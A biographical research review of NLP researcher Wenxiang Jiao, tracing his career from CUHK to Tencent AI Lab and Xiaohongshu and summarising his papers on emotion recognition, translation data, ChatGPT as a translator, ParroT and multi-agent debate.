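# Wenxiang Jiao: career and research from the Chinese University of Hong Kong to Tencent AI Lab and after

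## Who is Wenxiang Jiao, and with whom has he worked?

Wenxiang Jiao (焦文祥) is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. He received his doctorate from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) in 2021 and worked at Tencent AI Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, until 2025. He is now at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform that operates abroad as RedNote. He first studied how to recognize emotion in conversation, then machine translation. Since 2023 he has mostly studied large language models: how well they translate and reason, how they answer personality tests, and how users can get harmful text out of them. He has done nearly all of this work with others, much of it with the same half-dozen people.

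A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that answers prompts in ordinary language. It learns mostly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in large amounts of text, and is then tuned to follow instructions. Neural machine translation is an older technique that trains a network only to translate, using pairs of matching sentences in two languages, so the results depend heavily on the quality of the pairs. An LLM trained on much of the internet can also explain how to commit a crime, so developers add safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Jiao and his co-authors have tested more than once whether this training still works when requests look unlike the training examples because they are written in another language or in a cipher.

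### Education and posts

Jiao studied engineering at Nanjing University before moving into language research. He earned a bachelor's degree in information engineering in 2015 and a master's in optical engineering in 2017, according to CUHK's *JIAO Wenxiang*, a student profile from October 2020. An archived copy of CUHK's *Current Ph.D. Students* lists 2017 as the start of his doctorate. Irwin King and Michael Lyu, both professors in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering, supervised him jointly. By his final year he listed his interests as emotion recognition in conversation, multimodal learning (learning from several kinds of data, such as text and images) and neural machine translation.

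His thesis is titled *Effective Training with Data Engineering for Language Understanding and Generation*, according to a later version of CUHK's *Current Ph.D. Students*. The title matches the two halves of his doctoral work. "Understanding" fits the emotion papers, beginning with HiGRU, a 2019 model that labels the emotion in each turn of a dialogue. "Generation" fits the translation papers, beginning in 2020 with *Data Rejuvenation*, which is about training sentences from which a translation model learns little.

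*Data Rejuvenation* has two Tencent researchers among its authors, Zhaopeng Tu and Xing Wang, so Jiao's link with the company predates his job there. Lyu's group had been publishing with Tu since at least 2018. Jian Li, another of Lyu's doctoral students, wrote several papers with Tu on the inner workings of translation models. Shilin He, also a doctoral student of Lyu's, published with Tu and Xing Wang in 2019 before working with Jiao on *Data Rejuvenation*. Students often do such work as company interns, and Jiao may well have too, but author lists don't show in what capacity he worked with Tencent before 2021.

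Jiao joined Tencent AI Lab as a Senior Researcher in 2021. Tencent AI Lab's *Natural Language Processing (NLP) Research* lists the language group's subjects as text understanding, text generation, dialogue and machine translation, and Jiao worked mainly on machine translation in his first years there. He reports on his home page that in 2022 his team won first place for African languages at WMT, the annual machine translation conference, under both automatic and human evaluation. The team competed in the constrained track, where the organisers limit the data that entrants may use. That year, a paper he wrote with Yifan Hou and others on feeding facts from multilingual databases into language models won the best paper award at a workshop, and he gave an industrial talk at NLPCC, a Chinese conference on language processing.

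In 2025 he moved to Xiaohongshu, a platform that combines search with community features, as an LLM Algorithm Expert. In *Four years after ChatGPT, Xiaohongshu's AI restraint gives way to urgency*, Cheng describes the company as giving AI a more prominent place across its organisation while trying to protect the community that made it valuable. The Xiaohongshu role is still the current post on Jiao's home page, which also lists papers for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

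His work there has turned towards agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps by calling tools such as search or software interfaces. The best known is DeepAgent, which can choose from more than 16,000 tools. Two preprints from 2026 extend this work beyond text. OmniGAIA tests assistants with questions they can answer only by combining video, audio and images, and MMSkills stores reusable procedures for agents that work from visual input.

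Jiao says he studies "where large language models break", looking at reasoning, agency, safety and psychological behaviour, and turns what he finds into benchmarks, agents and alignment methods. What he builds deserves as much weight as the failures he finds. In *Learning to Ask* (2025), for example, Wenxuan Wang, Jiao and others found that agents tend to invent a missing detail when a user's instruction is incomplete, and proposed a method that prompts the agent to ask the user instead.

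The sentence describes his later work better than his whole career, though. Jiao now sorts his projects under four headings (general agents, LLM reasoning, LLM safety and LLM personality). Translation, which took up most of his early Tencent years, has no heading of its own and appears on his home page mainly through his 2023 study of ChatGPT as a translator. Emotion reappears under "personality", where he now studies the model rather than the human speaker. His views on the risks of AI are those he has published in his papers.

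### Collaborators

Jiao's most frequent co-author is Zhaopeng Tu. In December 2025, Jiao's entry in DBLP, a computer science bibliography, listed 36 journal and conference papers, and Tu is an author of 29. The two first worked together on translation and then on nearly everything else, including the multi-agent debate method (several copies of a model argue over an answer and a judge model decides), the psychological tests and the safety papers. Tu was a principal researcher at Tencent AI Lab in those years, and has since become head of digital human algorithms in the multimodal department of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI model division, where his team builds companion agents. The partnership seems to have stopped, or at least paused, when Jiao left, as Tu is not an author of any of the seven preprints that DBLP lists for Jiao from May 2025 onwards.

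Xing Wang, who co-wrote 16 of the 36 papers, was the translation specialist. He worked with Jiao on training data during Jiao's doctorate and later on sign language. One of their joint papers, which Zhengsheng Guo led in 2024, describes a system that translates between written text and sign language video without training on matched pairs. The network learns by rebuilding damaged text and video, then by translating from one to the other and back and comparing the result with the original. On two public datasets it performed nearly as well as systems trained on matched pairs, according to the abstract in the ACL Anthology's *Wenxiang Jiao*. Wang is now a senior researcher at TikTok, where he works on understanding multimodal content.

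Shuming Shi, a third Tencent colleague, co-wrote nine of the papers. They include the papers on the African-language system; ParroT, a method for teaching openly available language models to translate; and CipherChat, which tests whether safety training still works when the conversation is in cipher.

Jen-tse Huang and Wenxuan Wang came from Lyu's group. CUHK listed both as students while Jiao was still there, Huang from 2020, and both worked with him on the African-language system in 2022. Their interests then diverged somewhat. Huang led the papers that give language models psychological scales, which are standard questionnaires for measuring human traits and emotions. The best known of these papers is PsychoBench, which combines many of these scales into one test. Huang's background helps explain this choice. He writes that his undergraduate college at Peking University let him take courses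 in psychology, sociology, economics and philosophy alongside computer science. He finished his doctorate under Lyu in 2024 and is now a postdoctoral researcher with Mark Dredze at Johns Hopkins University.

Wenxuan Wang first wrote with Jiao about how models benefit from general training before they learn to translate. He then led papers on the safety of large language models (LLMs) across languages, on their tendency to give answers from English-speaking culture to people who ask in other languages, and on attacks against image generators. He also took his doctorate under Lyu and was a visiting student at the University of California, Los Angeles. He describes his field as the reliability and safety of LLMs and agents.

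Lyu co-authored 17 of the 36 papers, some of them long after Jiao had graduated. King co-authored six, the last in 2022. Lyu may have shaped the direction of the work, since much of his group studies software reliability, including finding faults in cloud services, reading system logs and testing programs. Wenxuan Wang and Huang had published a method for testing content moderation software in 2023. LogicAsker, a 2024 paper they co-authored with Lyu and Jiao, tests a chatbot in a similar way, by breaking logic down into elementary skills and checking the model on each. Jiao was working with people who looked for faults in software, though it would be too much to credit his interest in failure to this influence alone.

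Youliang Yuan is a doctoral student at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, supervised by Pinjia He, a regular co-author of Lyu's. Yuan says he worked on LLM safety as an intern under Tu at Tencent AI Lab, and later became a research intern at Xiaohongshu with Jiao as his mentor. He led CipherChat, with Jiao as second author, and then a training method that teaches a model to refuse at any point in an answer, even after it has begun to comply. More recently, Yuan and Jiao have studied proactivity, including whether a model points out a danger that the user has not asked about.

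Jiao's newer collaborators at Xiaohongshu include Jiarui Jin, an algorithm engineer who received his doctorate from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 and is a co-author of DeepAgent. Jin and Jiao also worked on Fints, a method for adapting a language model's answers to an individual user, with Yong Yu and Weinan Zhang, two of Jin's former doctoral advisers.

### Publication record and authorship

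The 36 papers in DBLP's December 2025 list are four journal articles and 32 conference papers, the earliest from 2019. Jiao published between one and four conference papers a year up to 2023, then 14 in 2024. DBLP also lists 48 preprints, but many of these are earlier versions of the same papers, so adding the two figures would count much of the work twice. The total for 2025 is somewhat too low because it omits *Learning to Ask*, which appeared at a conference that year, and includes the paper on awareness of risk only as a preprint, although the NeurIPS conference had accepted it. Jiao has announced six more acceptances for 2026, three of them at ACL.

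In this field the first name on a paper usually belongs to the person who did most of the work, and the last to a senior researcher. Jiao's place has shifted a good deal, as a count from DBLP's list makes plain:

| Years | Papers | Jiao first | Jiao second | Jiao third or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022–2023 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024–2025 | 22 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

Jiao's last first-author paper is ParroT, from 2023. Since then, he has co-written papers led by others, often several in a row by the same person. For example, Hexuan Deng is first author and Jiao second on a benchmark of newly coined words, a method for shrinking language models, and a preprint about shortening the models' reasoning.

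Author order alone understates Jiao's part in some of these papers. In *Publications*, he puts asterisks after certain names without giving a key. A single asterisk follows the first three names on the multi-agent debate paper, Tian Liang, Zhiwei He and Jiao, and by the usual convention means that they contributed equally. The same mark follows his name and Jinhui Ye's on a 2023 paper about sign language. A double asterisk follows only Jiao's name, on seven papers, and probably marks him as a corresponding author, who answers for a paper to its publisher and readers and has often supervised the work. One of the seven is PsychoBench, on which he is seventh of nine authors, a place that would otherwise suggest a minor contribution.

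The change fits what Yuan reports about his internship, and is common among researchers who move from a doctorate to a senior post in industry. It also affects how much credit for a result can go to Jiao himself. The emotion papers and the early translation papers are his in the ordinary sense. For the later work on psychology and safety, it is safer to assume that Huang, Wenxuan Wang or Yuan carried out most of the study and that Jiao helped to choose the question and guide the work, though one cannot tell from an author list how much he contributed.

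## What did his research as a doctoral student find?

Jiao's five first-author papers from his doctorate, three on emotion and two on translation, are mostly about training data. Emotion datasets are small and full of neutral remarks, while translation datasets are huge, but some of their examples are more useful than others. All five papers predate ChatGPT and use far smaller networks than today's language models, so their scores are now only of historical interest.

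### Emotion from text alone

Emotion recognition in conversation is the task of labelling each utterance (a turn or unit of speech) in a dialogue with the emotion its speaker expresses. The words alone are often not enough to identify the emotion. In *HiGRU*, Jiao, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe a scene from the sitcom *Friends* in which the characters keep saying "okay". Ross says it angrily to Rachel, she replies with a neutral "okay", and a moment later she says it with joy because a nurse has found a free room. Punctuation helps a little, since the neutral "okay" ends in a full stop and the other two in exclamation marks, but only the surrounding dialogue distinguishes the angry one from the joyful one.

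HiGRU stands for hierarchical gated recurrent units. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a small network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, with learned "gates" that control how much of the old summary it retains. HiGRU has two levels of GRUs. The word-level GRU processes an utterance in both directions, and the model condenses the result into a single vector (a list of numbers). The utterance-level GRU then processes these vectors in the order of the dialogue, again in both directions, so that the vector for "okay" reflects what people said before and after it. A final layer turns that vector into a probability for each emotion.

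Stacking levels tends to dilute the original information, so one variant reattaches the original word and utterance vectors at each level. The fullest version, HiGRU-sf, adds self-attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw directly on every other position instead of relying on the running summary.

HiGRU can give rare emotions more weight in training. Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. When most utterances are neutral, a network can do fairly well by predicting "neutral" most of the time. EmotionPush, a set of private Facebook Messenger chats, has 9,855 neutral utterances and 140 angry ones. HiGRU therefore multiplies the loss on each utterance by a weight proportional to 1/I^α, where I is the number of training utterances with that emotion and α is a setting between 0 and 1.5. At α = 0 all utterances count the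 same, while at α = 1 each utterance of an emotion with a tenth as many examples gets ten times the weight.

The main test used four emotions from IEMOCAP, a dataset of about 12 hours of dialogue between pairs of actors. Using only the transcripts, HiGRU-sf reached a weighted accuracy of 82.1%, meaning it labeled that share of the utterances correctly. The best earlier model, a conversational memory network (CMN), had reached 77.6% using text, video and audio.

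The abstract's figure of at least 8.7% improvement on IEMOCAP is a relative gain, from 74.1% for the text-only CMN to 80.6% for the simplest HiGRU, a difference of 6.5 percentage points. Only part of the gain comes from the new design. When Jiao and colleagues rebuilt an older model called bcLSTM with their weighted loss, it scored 77.7% on text, up from a published 73.6%, and matched the CMN that also used video and audio. HiGRU-sf scored 4.4 points higher than this rebuilt model. The CMN with all three inputs was still much better at recognizing anger, with about 90% correct against 75%, so voices and faces probably carry information that a transcript leaves out.

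On the *Friends* data, the ranking of the models depends on the measure. SA-BiLSTM had a weighted accuracy of 79.8%, against 74.4% for HiGRU. The HiGRU paper leaves the SA-BiLSTM figure blank, but Jiao, Lyu and King reported it a year later in *Exploiting Unsupervised Data for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2020). HiGRU-sf led on the average over the four emotions, which counts each equally, with 68.9% against 59.6% for SA-BiLSTM and 62.5% for the winner of a 2018 competition on the same data. SA-BiLSTM got 90% of the neutral utterances right but only 31% of the sad ones. About 69% of the utterances in these four classes are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have a weighted accuracy of roughly 69% and an average over emotions of 25%. The average is surely the better guide for detecting emotion, though HiGRU's higher average comes with more neutral utterances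 mislabelled as emotional.

### Emotion in real time

HiGRU uses the utterances that follow the one it labels, which a chatbot in the middle of a conversation can't do. *Real-Time Emotion Recognition via Attention Gated Hierarchical Memory Network* (Jiao, Lyu and King, 2019), presented at the AAAI conference in 2020, introduced AGHMN, a model built for this case. AGHMN stores only recent utterances, by default 40 on IEMOCAP and 10 on MELD, another dataset drawn from *Friends*.

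For each new utterance, the model gives every remembered one an attention weight, which is higher the better the two vectors match. The usual next step, soft attention, adds up the weighted memories and so loses their order. AGHMN instead runs a GRU through the memories in sequence and updates its summary by the rule

hₖ = aₖ · h̃ₖ + (1 − aₖ) · hₖ₋₁

Here aₖ is the attention weight of memory k, h̃ₖ is the candidate summary that the GRU computes after processing that memory, and hₖ₋₁ is the summary so far. A memory with a weight near zero leaves the summary almost unchanged.

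The researchers scored the model by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds. On IEMOCAP, with six emotions, AGHMN reached 63.5, against 59.8 for the best earlier model, DialogueRNN. On MELD it reached 58.1 against 55.9. AGHMN's IEMOCAP score can't be compared with HiGRU's, because HiGRU was tested on four emotions and scored by a different measure.

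Jiao and colleagues also changed parts of the model to find where the gain came from. Replacing the new rule with soft attention lowered F1 on IEMOCAP only to 62.2. Replacing the word-level GRU with a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words, lowered it to 60.2, barely above DialogueRNN. So the memory mechanism in the title seems to have mattered less than processing each utterance well, which HiGRU had already done. The score for "happy", the rarest emotion in IEMOCAP, rose from 33.8 to 52.1. On MELD, though, the best version scored only 11.5 on fear and 14.0 on disgust.

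### Learning from film subtitles

A larger weight doesn't add training examples, and labelling emotions by hand is slow and costly, so Jiao, Lyu and King used unlabelled conversations in their 2020 paper. They cut English film and television subtitles from 2016 into 58,360 training conversations. To train the model without human labels, they removed one utterance from a conversation, mixed it with utterances from elsewhere, and had the model pick the one that belonged in the gap.

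The model, PRE-CODE, has the same two levels as HiGRU. To fill in a missing utterance, it combines a forward summary of everything before the gap with a backward summary of everything after it, then compares the result with each candidate's vector. The medium-sized version picked the right utterance 73.8% of the time from five candidates and 60.4% from eleven, compared with 20% and 9% for random guessing. The researchers then added a layer for emotion labels and trained the model further on the ordinary emotion datasets.

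The subtitle exercise raised F1 averaged over emotions from 78.6 to 81.5 on IEMOCAP and from 62.4 to 65.9 on *Friends*, compared with the same network without it, and by at least two points on three other datasets. About half of the gain on IEMOCAP remained when Jiao and colleagues carried over only the word-level part, so the model had apparently learned about both single utterances and how they follow one another. The largest version was the best at filling gaps but did worse than the medium one at recognising emotions, perhaps because the labelled datasets were too small to adjust so many parameters.

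The paper describes errors in a scene from *Friends* where Joey cheers on a woman called Lydia and the correct label for most of his lines is joy. Without pre-training on subtitles, the network tends to label lines with exclamation marks as angry and lines with full stops as neutral. PRE-CODE corrects some of the longer lines, but it still labels the one-word line "Push!" as anger all three times it occurs. The researchers suggest that sound and video might help.

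Current language models do better but have not solved the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Feel?*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for it and reached weighted F1 scores of 72.0 on IEMOCAP and 70.4 on MELD, though their models used some information from the whole dialogue, which AGHMN did not have. Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, found that openly available models without such training still often miss fear and disgust and have trouble with exclamations. They also found that human annotators strongly agreed on the label in only 35% of cases, so some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

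Jiao and his co-authors had encountered the labelling problem themselves. In each of the HiGRU and AGHMN papers, they point to an utterance for which they consider the model's label at least as plausible as the official one.

### Repairing translation data

In translation, by contrast, training data was plentiful. The standard English–German training set of the time had about 4.5 million sentence pairs and the English–French one 35.5 million, so the question was whether all of them were useful. In *Data Rejuvenation*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) looked for inactive examples, which are sentence pairs that teach a model little or even harm it. Jiao did this work mainly as an intern at Tencent AI Lab, according to a note in the paper.

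The method trains three models in turn:

1. An identification model learns from all the data. The researchers then compute how much probability it gives to the human translation in each pair, adjusted for length, and count the lowest 10% as inactive.
2. A rejuvenation model learns from the other 90% and translates the source sentences of the inactive pairs afresh. Its output replaces the human translations.
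3. The final model learns from the 90% and the relabelled 10% together.

The researchers measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how far a translation shares words and short phrases with a human reference translation. BLEU is cheap and repeatable, but a good translation in different words can score badly, and it is most useful for comparing similar systems on the same test. These are the scores for English to German with a standard-sized model:

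| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All original pairs | 27.5 |
| Lowest-probability 10% removed | 27.8 |
| Lowest-probability 10% relabelled | 28.3 |
| Random 10% removed | 27.4 |
| Random 10% relabelled | 27.3 |

The random 10% is the important control because machine-made translations might have helped whichever pairs they replaced. They helped only when they replaced the pairs that the model had found hardest. The gain was modest but consistent, at 0.5 to 0.8 points with several kinds of network and in both language pairs. For a large model, the whole procedure took 97 hours instead of 32. Using one model both to find and to relabel the pairs reduced this to 65 hours, with almost the same score.

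The inactive pairs were mostly the same across models. When Jiao and colleagues varied the random starting point, the size or the type of network, more than 80% of the lowest tenth stayed the same, so the difficulty seems to lie in the data. Bad translations seem to explain only some of it, since only 32% of the inactive pairs were also among the noisiest tenth by an established measure of noise.

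Many seem to be free translations instead. In one English sentence, the Second World War "finished the destruction of the first". The German translator had written, roughly, that the second war then did its part and destroyed the rest. The rejuvenation model replaced this with a literal version. The direction of translation also matters. In the test set, where the original language is known, 69% of the pairs in the lowest tenth were originally written in German and translated into English, compared with about half of the whole set.

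"Rejuvenation" is a somewhat flattering name, because the method often replaces a translator's freer sentence with a plainer one that a network can learn more easily. BLEU alone can't show whether the final model's style also becomes plainer.

### Choosing sentences for self-training

Text in one language is far easier to find than sentences paired with their translations. In self-training, a "teacher" model translates this monolingual text, and a "student" model learns from both the machine-made pairs and the human ones. Researchers usually chose the monolingual sentences at random. In *Self-Training Sampling with Monolingual Data Uncertainty for Neural Machine Translation*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2021) began by showing that simply adding more sentences helps little. The student scored 36.2 BLEU from English to German with 8 million added sentences and only 36.5 with 40 million.

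They chose by uncertainty instead. From the human-translated pairs they built a dictionary that lists, for each English word, its possible translations and their probabilities. The uncertainty of a word is the entropy of that list,

H(x) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x)

where y runs over the translations of the word x. It is zero for a word with a single translation and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. The uncertainty of a sentence is the average over its words. This needs no trial translations, which would take far too long for 200 million sentences.

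To test the idea, the researchers sorted 40 million sentences by uncertainty into five equal groups and trained a student on each. Results improved from the first group to the fourth, then dropped in the fifth. The most uncertain sentences contained more rare words, and the teacher seemed to translate them poorly, so the student was learning from bad translations. The final method therefore makes a sentence's chance of selection rise with the square of its uncertainty, up to a threshold that 90% of the sentences in the human-translated data fall below. Above that threshold, a penalty lowers the chance, which reaches zero at twice the threshold.

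In the full-scale experiment, self-training with random selection raised the average BLEU score from 35.3 to 37.3 for English to German, and the new method, selection by uncertainty, raised it to 38.4. For English to Chinese, the score rose from 39.8 to 40.7 with random selection and to 41.3 with selection by uncertainty. The new method's gains over random selection were 1.1 and 0.6 BLEU.

Jiao and colleagues attribute this to better translation of difficult sentences, but their evidence is mixed. The most uncertain third of the English–German test sentences improved most, in relative terms, over a model without self-training. The relevant comparison for the method is with random selection, over which the easiest third gained 1.8 points and the hardest only 1.0. The figures for rare words fit the explanation better, since accuracy rose by 0.9 points over random selection on rare words and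 by 0.4 on more common ones.

In both papers, the network learns from difficult source sentences paired with machine translations, which are usually simpler than human ones. The two approaches are therefore less opposed than they seem, though one makes hard examples easier and the other selects hard sentences. Tencent used the selection method to improve the core translation engine of TranSmart, its interactive translation system.

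## What has his work shown about language models as translators, reasoners and agents?

Self-training is most useful where translated sentence pairs are scarce, and in 2022 Jiao applied it at Tencent to African languages with far less data than German or Chinese. *Tencent's Multilingual Machine Translation System for WMT22 Large-Scale African Languages* (Jiao, Tu and colleagues, 2022) describes the company's winning entry in that year's WMT competition. The system covered 24 African languages plus English and French, and the organisers scored it on 100 translation directions, about half of them between two African languages.

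### One system for 24 African languages

Some of the language pairs had no training sentences, so the team used earlier models to produce them through self-training and back-translation, which starts from real text in the target language and translates it into the source language. The team tagged the machine-made side of each sentence pair.

Languages with more data also tend to dominate training, so the team used distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well under many possible mixes of the language pairs and so puts more weight on the pairs it translates less well. Finally, because languages in a shared network have to share its limited capacity, the team divided the target languages into five groups, mostly by region, and tuned a separate copy of the model for each group.

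Average BLEU on a public test set rose from 15.5 to 17.95, but the three techniques contributed unequally. With the same amount of further training, robust optimisation gave 16.7 and ordinary training 15.5. Grouping the languages added only 0.13. Training directly on the enlarged, partly machine-made data lowered the score, so the team used that data only to pretrain a larger network, which it then tuned on cleaner sentences. Much of the remaining gain came at this stage, but the effects of network size, longer training and extra data are hard to separate.

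English and French benefited most. Translation into English improved by 4.9 points, but translation between African languages improved by only 1.4. In the official test, the Tencent system averaged 14.1 BLEU overall, ahead of the runner-up's 13.3, but only 8.0 between African languages. *The VolcTrans System for WMT22 Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2022) reported an average of 17.3 in the competition's other track, which allowed outside data. The additional data may have helped more than any of the winning team's techniques.

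### ChatGPT as a translator

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had not trained specifically to translate, a few weeks after that competition. In *Is ChatGPT A Good Translator?*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) were among the first to compare ChatGPT with commercial translation products. They first asked ChatGPT for suitable prompts and condensed its suggestions into three. The best was a plain request to "provide the translation" into a named language, though the three prompts' scores differed by only 1.5 BLEU for Chinese-to-English translation.

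The main test used German, English, Romanian and Chinese in all 12 directions. ChatGPT was then available only through a web page that couldn't handle large batches, so the researchers drew just 50 sentences at random from each test set. These are some of the BLEU scores:

| Direction | Google Translate | ChatGPT, December 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 45.0 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
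| English to German | 41.2 | 38.9 | 45.7 |
| Chinese to English | 31.7 | 24.7 | 28.5 |
| Romanian to Chinese | 39.1 | 30.8 | 37.8 |
| English to Romanian | 46.0 | 24.9 | not tested |

ChatGPT came close to Google Translate between English and German but did much worse when one of the languages was Chinese, and it scored barely half as high as Google Translate when translating into Romanian. It also did worse on medical abstracts and Reddit comments, but slightly better on transcribed speech, possibly because it was trained for conversation.

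For distant languages, the researchers tried "pivot prompting", having the model translate into English first and then into the target language, within a single reply. This raised the score for German to Chinese from 30.8 to 34.7 and for Romanian to Chinese from 27.5 to 34.2. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because an update to ChatGPT in January 2023 had made its direct translations worse. Compared with the December version's direct translations, pivot prompting gained only 0.2 points from German and 3.4 from Romanian.

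GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, closed most of the gap in March 2023, and Jiao and colleagues changed the paper's subtitle from "A Preliminary Study" to "Yes With GPT-4 As The Engine". Their human evaluation supports the new subtitle better than BLEU does. Three annotators ranked the Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which system had made them, and put GPT-4 first, alone or tied, for 32 of the 50 sentences, against 20 for Google Translate and 11 for the older ChatGPT. Google Translate still had the higher BLEU score, apparently because GPT-4 chose good wordings that differed from the reference.

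With 50 sentences, a difference of one or two BLEU points could easily be chance, and the researchers note that ChatGPT's answers varied from one attempt to the next. The 21-point gap for translation into Romanian is much less likely to be chance, but the six directions used to test GPT-4 did not include it. Romanian is also an official language of the European Union, so the result is weak evidence about Wolof or Luo. The test sentences had been public since 2021, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the model had trained on them.

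The study also left out whole documents, where language models may have an advantage. In *ChatGPT as a Translation Engine* (2025), researchers at the company Yaraku found that ChatGPT translated Japanese into English better when given a whole document than one sentence at a time.

Language models have since overtaken the products that set the standard in 2023. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) compares 60 systems from the 2025 WMT competition, and professional annotators judged half of the 30 language pairs. Dranch, one of the paper's co-authors, interprets the results in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025), giving Google's Gemini 2.5 the most wins and placing Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex below the large language models on every task.

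Researchers now compare machine translation with the work of human translators. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranked the 2026 entries using an automatic measure. Machine translations that people had corrected came first overall, GPT 5.5 was near the top, and translations that people wrote from scratch were in the middle. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that machine systems now beat the human reference on accuracy, although the ranking of systems changed with the evaluation method.

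Tom Kocmi, who helps run WMT, told the language-industry outlet Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable, partly because the human translators in such tests work under time pressure. Results also depend on how hard the test is. In *North Small Translate* (2026), Kocmi and colleagues describe an older WMT test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 test as much harder.

### Teaching an open model from human corrections

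In 2023, outsiders could use ChatGPT but not retrain it. In *ParroT*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to give openly available models similar translation skills. They worked mainly with LLaMA-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta that could barely translate on request. Their data came from past WMT competitions and included about 51,000 carefully translated sentence pairs and many machine translations in which experts had marked the errors.

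ParroT turns this material into written instructions. The simplest kind is a request for a translation, with the human one as the answer. The other two kinds add a "hint" field. Contrastive instructions pair a better translation with a worse one and mark which is preferred. Error-guided instructions pair a flawed translation with a description of its errors. In one example, the hint is "A translation with major accuracy/mistranslation errors could be", and the answer is an English sentence about food supplies "on marketing", with those two words marked as the error. After training, a user can put "no errors" in the hint field.

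Unlike *Data Rejuvenation*, which replaced difficult examples, ParroT keeps bad translations and labels them as bad. The scores below are BLEU on the WMT 2022 tests, all for versions of LLaMA-7b except the last row:

| Training and prompt | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 27.8 | 20.2 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
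| Plus human translations | 26.6 | 24.0 | 18.1 | 27.1 |
| Plus hints in training, none in use | 27.3 | 24.7 | 18.9 | 28.2 |
| Same model, "no errors" hint | 27.4 | 26.1 | 20.2 | 30.3 |
| WMT 2022 winners | 33.7 | 38.4 | 33.5 | 54.3 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary human translations. The "no errors" hint raised scores by up to 2.2 points without further training, though by almost nothing from German to English. Asking for minor errors lowered scores on COMET, an automatic measure that follows human judgement more closely than BLEU, and asking for major errors lowered them further, so the model had learned something about what counts as an error. Experts had marked errors in only two of the four translation directions, so the team estimated error severity in the others from COMET scores.

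The preference hint failed. In a smaller English-to-German test, asking for the preferred translation cut BLEU from 30.8 to 23.1, and asking for the one *not* preferred gave 29.2. Jiao and colleagues suspect that the competing translations were too similar in quality, so the model learned superficial differences in wording. Explaining what was wrong with a translation apparently helped the model more than only indicating which translation was preferred.

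ParroT remained far behind specialised systems. Model size also still matters, as small open models such as Qwen 3.5-9b are consistently near the bottom of Kim, Park and Kim's 2026 ranking.

### Letting models argue

Liang, He, Jiao and colleagues (2023) found in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that asking a model to check its own work often fails to improve its answer. They attribute this to "degeneration of thought", in which a model that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas through further reflection, even if the answer is wrong. When they made a model reflect for five rounds, it rarely contradicted its previous answer.

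Their remedy uses three copies of a model. One debater proposes an answer, and a second, told to disagree, gives its reasons and an alternative. After each round, a judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution and ends it if so. If there is still no solution after three rounds, the judge picks an answer from the transcript.

The researchers chose two tasks in which the obvious answer is usually wrong. The first is translating ambiguous Chinese sentences into English. In one, the literal wording is that an army "ate up" an enemy division. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both translated it that way, but in the debate the second debater argued for "eliminate", and the judge agreed. The second task is a set of 200 arithmetic puzzles. In one, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3. Her average speed is 1.5, not 2, because she spends more time climbing.

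| Method | Puzzles correct | Human rating, ambiguous words (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 26.0% | 3.14 |
| GPT-3.5, step-by-step reasoning | 28.0% | – |
| GPT-3.5, self-reflection | 27.5% | 3.43 |
| GPT-3.5, majority vote over several answers | 29.5% | – |
| GPT-3.5, debate | 37.0% | 3.78 |
| GPT-4 alone | 51.0% | 3.41 |

The paper emphasises that GPT-3.5 with debate can beat GPT-4 at translation, which it did on the 200 sentences with ambiguous words. The two were practically level on the 800 sentences with ambiguous grammar, and GPT-4 was far ahead on the puzzles.

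More debate did not help. Ratings fell when the researchers added a third and a fourth debater, and instructions to disagree on every point worked less well than milder ones. Most debates ended after one round, and forcing them to continue made the translations worse. The researchers also warn that a judge favours debaters built on its own model. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it chose the GPT-4 side more often, whichever position that side took. But GPT-4 was also the better model, so it may have won because its arguments were better.

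A more serious problem is that debate uses more computing. On the puzzles, it generated 2.46 times as much text as step-by-step reasoning, not counting the computing needed to reread a growing transcript. A fair test would let the simpler methods use as much computing as debate.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to debate. Smit, Duckworth and colleagues (2024) found in *Should we be going MAD?* that debate systems, including this one, did not reliably beat a majority vote over independent answers. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*. The methods often failed to beat step-by-step reasoning or a majority vote despite using more computing, and would presumably do even worse in a comparison with equal computing.

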